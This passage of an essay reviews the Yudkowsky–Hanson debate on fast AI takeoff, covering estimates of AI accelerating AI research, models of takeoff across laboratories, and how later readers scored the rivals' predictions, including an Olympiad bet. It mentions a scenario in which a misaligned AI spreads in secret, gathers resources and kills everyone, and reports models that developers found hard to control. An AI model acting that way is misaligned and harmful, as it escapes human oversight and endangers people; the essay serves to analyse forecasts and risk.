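However, the researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI ability depends on both software and training compute, and the growth of compute had not changed. If each had contributed half of the old progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments do not speed up, the researchers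 must work nine times as fast to triple the output. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas have become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times, which fits, but such reports are a weak check because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. In a July note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) had guessed that a speed-up of about 3.5 times would be enough to double the overall pace of research and development. That target is easier to meet because software does not have to make up for compute that grows at its old rate. The gap between 3.5 and 10 shows how much these calculations depend on assumptions about bottlenecks.

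Cotra compares the result to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This is nearly the same as Yudkowsky's story of chip engineers who run on their own chips, except that his engineers' robots and sensors sped up with them. Anthropic's experiments still run only as fast as the chips allow, so a tenfold gain for researchers produces only a twofold gain in progress.

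Researchers and commentators disagree about what happens next. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had already put the chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), some experts expected full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw AI's part in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

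METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Forecasts of a very fast rise depend on AI gaining this ability. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

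### One laboratory or several?

All three laboratories use AI heavily in their own research, and none has a large lead over the others. If Anthropic really had been progressing at 1.9 times its old rate while the field progressed at 1.4 times, it would have gained on the field by about half a year of progress at the old rate in one year. METR's explanations for that difference concern how well the index measures each company's models, so even this modest lead is uncertain.

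Burtsev's model includes a version of takeoff that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described clearly in 2008. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 more units at the same laboratory and, through published papers, departing staff and shared tools, 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory's own feedback loop is above 1, but progress across the pair accelerates because each unit leads to 1.1 more in total. Recursive self-improvement of this kind would produce the global takeoff that Hanson thought more likely.

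If secrecy halves what the laboratories leak, the spillover falls to 0.2, each unit leads to only 0.9 more, and the acceleration dies away. Anthropic's redactions may therefore slow the whole industry for now, and such secrecy can prevent a global takeoff. But once one laboratory's own loop passes 1, that laboratory can accelerate alone, and secrecy can then help produce a local takeoff because the other laboratories learn nothing from it.

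The source of the gains doesn't neatly match either Yudkowsky's picture or Hanson's. The research is done by well-funded companies rather than a small team in a basement. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the laboratories pay for their computing with investors' money and income from customers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop: better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. Hanson expected machine intelligence to grow through trade like this, and chip makers and power companies share in the proceeds.

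Yudkowsky's explanation for Engelbart's failure, that the loop stays weak while people do most of the inventing, also holds up fairly well. Word processors and the mouse did not double the pace of computer science in a year, but coding agents, which take over part of the thinking, may have done so at one company. METR could not publicly describe some of its evidence, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can say little about whether the gains came from a few deep insights or from the thousands of small ones that Hanson would predict.

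### Where the two men stand now

Yudkowsky's argument no longer depends on foom. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that developers cannot control what an AI will want, and that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone while pursuing some other goal. They want an international ban on building superintelligent AI. In the book's scenario, the AI spreads in secret and gathers resources before it makes itself much smarter.

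Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected in a review that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still needed foom. They hold that people get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a misaligned one would prevent a second. Collier found this much less convincing if AI improves gradually, since engineers could then learn from earlier systems that are almost as capable. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument does not depend on speed. He said that however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that is strong enough to defeat humanity, and engineers will have run all their earlier tests on systems that were not.

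Harms is right that there will be a first such system however fast AI improves. But with slower progress, that system would differ less from the last one people tested, and they would have had longer to study that one, so Collier is right that a gradual rise would improve the odds. How much depends on whether developers use the time. The models Axios described are a discouraging example, since Anthropic and OpenAI had found them hard to control and were debating what to do while competing to build the next ones.

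Hanson still thinks a sudden local takeover is very unlikely, but he now also addresses the other half of the argument. In his September 2025 blog post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he argued that the book's reasoning proves too much. If minds that arise from a process nobody controls end up with values we would hate, the same should be true of our descendants, whose culture and eventually brains will change in ways we cannot foresee. On this view, people who fear AI for that reason should also fear almost any long future.

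He also doubts that the transition must come soon. He has argued in recent years that falling birth rates will shrink the world's population and economy and nearly halt innovation, which could delay human-level machines for a very long time if they have not arrived by then. Anthropic's measurements are evidence against a long delay, although they come from one year and from tasks with clear answers.

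His comparison with descendants also depends on speed more than he allows. Human values have changed over generations, slowly enough that older people could resist the changes they disliked or get used to them. If AI research keeps accelerating, values could change as much within a few years, among minds that people did not raise and the strongest of which they may never have met.

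## How later readers scored the predictions

Nobody can yet score the debate's main forecasts, because no foom has happened and Yudkowsky set no deadline for one. But he and Hanson also made smaller predictions that events could test sooner, and several people have since tried to judge whose were more accurate.

The fullest attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. To avoid picking out unusually good or bad predictions from two long careers, 1a3orn judged only the 2013 book, and kept to questions on which strong evidence had arrived since the debate. Most of these concerned points that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made several times. For each question, 1a3orn asked whether someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by events.

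This rule has an exact form when forecasters state probabilities. If someone gives an outcome the probability p, their surprise when it happens, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂(p)

An outcome to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance surprises them by one bit, and one they gave 25% surprises them by two. Hanson and Yudkowsky stated hardly any probabilities for these questions, so 1a3orn had to judge from the text how confident each had been.

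### Three verdicts to two

| Question | Verdict of 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would hand-coded AI or brain emulation come first? | Yudkowsky, who said AI |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Does progress depend on large amounts of compute? | Hanson, who stressed hardware more |
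| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Unclear |
| Do simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear, and Yudkowsky probably never predicted it |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded from a small sample that Hanson's record looked a little better. Someone who cared a great deal about Cyc could call it a draw, and someone with other priorities could think Hanson did much better. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a small point for emulation, because both men had been very unsure about dates.

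The score depends on how the questions are divided. The two about sharing are so similar that 1a3orn said one mirrored the other, and counting them as one ties the score at two each. 1a3orn also wrote that OpenAI's Dota 2 program could not train without starting from human data, which contradicts OpenAI's own account.

### Verdicts that readers reversed

Commenters under the post disputed several verdicts. At least two scored the question about sharing knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. One argued that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse almost nothing, which Yudkowsky would have guessed but which is very surprising on Hanson's view. If they are right, Yudkowsky leads three to two.

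They mostly agreed with 1a3orn about what engineers can do, such as merging related networks or training one model on another's answers. They disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had said this would be hard. He had written about AIs trading "cognitive content". Yudkowsky does fairly well if that means a network's internal concepts, but Hanson wins if it means anything useful the network has learned.

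The verdict on sharing improvements has a similar problem. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's improvements to itself would not spread to other projects if their designs were still as incompatible as in 2008. The designs converged, so his condition was not met. A strict judge can count this as a mistake, since he expected incompatible designs, while a lenient one can say the prediction was never tested. 1a3orn also judged him by human improvements to the transformer, although he was writing about changes an AI makes to its own code. One commenter thought 1a3orn had misunderstood him on this point.

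One commenter argued that AI progress had been limited mainly by researchers' time and ideas rather than by compute, which favours Yudkowsky. In this thought experiment, researchers in 2008 receive the paper that introduced the transformer, along with some later ones. They could have joined existing graphics chips into a supercomputer and had a small language model working within about a year. With modern chips but no papers, they would have needed many years to invent what runs on them.

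1a3orn replied by citing AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its main components were already known, but its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. Its error rate in a leading competition was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. 1a3orn agreed that ideas matter, and would also rather have sent the transformer paper back in time than the chips, but asked what important system had ever worked without a lot of computing. Nobody can run that experiment, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so the chips and the paper would each have been much less useful without the other.

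In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky defended his claim by saying that recent results had needed so much computing because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but this defence makes his claim much harder to test, because the way people actually built AI can't refute it.

One reader disputed even the verdict on Cyc, giving the point to Hanson because they considered hand-written logic the only path to general intelligence. That view is very hard to defend now. But after reading the whole discussion, a reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about how it turned out.

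### Garfinkel on confidence

Ben Garfinkel, who also examined the economic record, asked in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people believed this partly because of who had said it.

Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions and said he had cherry-picked them. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's third example was the foom debate.

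Garfinkel thought that a forecast as extreme as foom needed very strong reasons, and he found four weak ones in the book:

- A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer's operating system.
- A small improvement in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees.
- Natural selection, which is a simple process, produced the human mind.

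He accepted that the genome might show that a fairly short program could produce a human-level mind. But a short program can still need enormous computing power, so the argument does little to show whether insight or hardware is the obstacle. This is a good objection, and language models illustrate it, since their basic design is simple but training them is very expensive.

Garfinkel was less fair about the size of the jump. In his main text, he wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. The figure was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky had replied that it didn't sound right except for the period after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and more afterwards. Garfinkel quoted this reply in a footnote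 and correctly said that even a factor of 10¹⁰ would be extreme.

Garfinkel also thought that Hanson had been closer to right about the importance of compute and data. But he did not want to defend Hanson's overall performance, because Hanson had praised Cyc and expected too many separate modules.

An AI safety researcher replied that Yudkowsky had made big claims in a new field, where "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people who say little of interest never accumulate embarrassing mistakes. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but said this did not make his probabilities unusually reliable. Another reader was amazed that anyone could think deep learning had vindicated Hanson, and pointed out that many researchers had come to take Yudkowsky's concerns seriously.

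Garfinkel answered with an example. Suppose that in 2020 someone gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates but stay closer to zero than to 50%. Their move towards the first person's estimate doesn't show that 50% was sensible.

Garfinkel later admitted that he had not supported his conclusion about deference well enough and should have explained how he chose his examples. He still thought the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify very high confidence in a fast takeoff. This criticism would remain valid even if a foom happened, because a poorly supported forecast can still come true.

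In 2022 he also thought that Yudkowsky's prediction would very likely fail. METR's findings at Anthropic make that failure less certain, but they do not support the part of the forecast about a basement.

### Yudkowsky on his own record

Yudkowsky has rated his side of the debate much higher. He told Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" and had expected developers to train AI separately for many specific fields. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. He said the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than he had predicted, because GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had expected and was good at more things.

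1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. The closest passage, about an economy that makes toasters but not light bulbs, does not mention a simple design. Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere, but he was claiming credit for a forecast that readers can't find in the published debate. 1a3orn advised people to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

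Another LessWrong commenter rejected the idea of a spectrum with Hanson at one end and Yudkowsky at the other, and argued that deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways. Language models fit Yudkowsky's view in having one general design instead of many specialised parts, and Hanson's in needing vast amounts of computing and human text. A judge who looks at only one of these features can therefore find a clear winner.

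The same commenter doubted another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and simpler minds. If so, an AI should cross the human range very quickly once it reaches the bottom. Someone replied that at chess and Go, programs had gone from worse than people to better than all of them within years, and sometimes within months. The commenter answered that the argument is about relative times, and that computers usually move fairly smoothly through the range of human ability without speeding up in the top half.

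### Side questions and hindsight

Most of the scored questions matter to the debate only because they bear on foom, and some bear on it very little. Suppose someone gives foom a 10% chance. They think that AIs would find it easy to share knowledge in 60% of the futures with a foom and in 80% of the futures without one. When they learn that sharing is easy, their new estimate is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.7%

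Hanson could therefore win this question outright and earn a full point from a judge who counts verdicts. He would get much less credit from a judge who asks how likely foom is now, which is the question he cared about.

Hanson liked the Cyc project, which failed, so he lost that question. But language models need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which supports the belief that had attracted him to Cyc, that an AI has to know a great deal. Readers will therefore reach opposite results depending on whether they score his judgment of the project or his reason for liking it.

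Hindsight also affects the verdicts, because under 1a3orn's rule, people have to imagine how surprised they would have been by something they already know. 1a3orn thought the growth of computing after 2012 would have been extremely surprising to anyone who believed Yudkowsky. A commenter replied that nobody in 2008 would have been surprised that a working program works better on a bigger computer, but added that this might itself be hindsight.

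Readers' judgments also depended on when they made them. One reader recalled moving a long way towards Yudkowsky after AlphaGo. 1a3orn was writing in 2023, when the most impressive systems had learned from human text on huge machines. Anyone scoring the debate today would also have to consider AI that speeds up AI research, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted than anything in 1a3orn's table.

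### An Olympiad forecast with numbers

Yudkowsky later took part in a forecast with much clearer terms. In late 2021, he, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra discussed in writing how sudden the rise of AI would be. Christiano expected it to be more gradual than Yudkowsky did, and the two looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon be resolved.

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students get six problems over two days. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 under the rules of a public challenge. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano at first thought an AI could not do it by 2025, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

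In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest and kept to the time limits. He gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually number six. Yudkowsky gave more than 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", but no figure for the hardest problem. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

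Even under these terms, an AI finished in November 2025 and then tested on that July's problems would have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about similar cases for months. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano published detailed rules for how he would judge the result. They allowed 4.5 hours for each day's problems and ruled out partial credit and picking the best of a hundred separate attempts. He would have given the looser version a probability of about 10%.

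In 2024 a Google system reached silver level but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, models from both companies solved the first five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO had certified only Google's result, since OpenAI had not entered. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved to yes.

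Both men gave numbers, so anyone can calculate their scores. The table also includes a reader's estimate of 30%, posted under Christiano's terms, and treats Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, as Christiano did.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Surprise at a gold | Surprise if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
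| The reader | 30% | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits |

An AI won gold, so Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, as they had agreed beforehand. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. Both had thought gold unlikely, and the reader beat Yudkowsky by nearly one bit.

One such result is weak evidence about who forecasts better. If 16% was exactly the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits from a question like this, so he would need about twenty such questions to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano also said that he moved from "out of reach" to 8% because he had misjudged how hard the problems were, and that he had seen no new AI progress in between.

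Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had worried that a specialised theorem prover might win gold in an easy year. The year was easy, but language models won gold, and OpenAI said it had used general methods and no tools.

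The forecast was also only loosely related to the argument that had led to it. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also thought he would learn little from it about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Yudkowsky had suggested questions closer to the dispute, such as whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.
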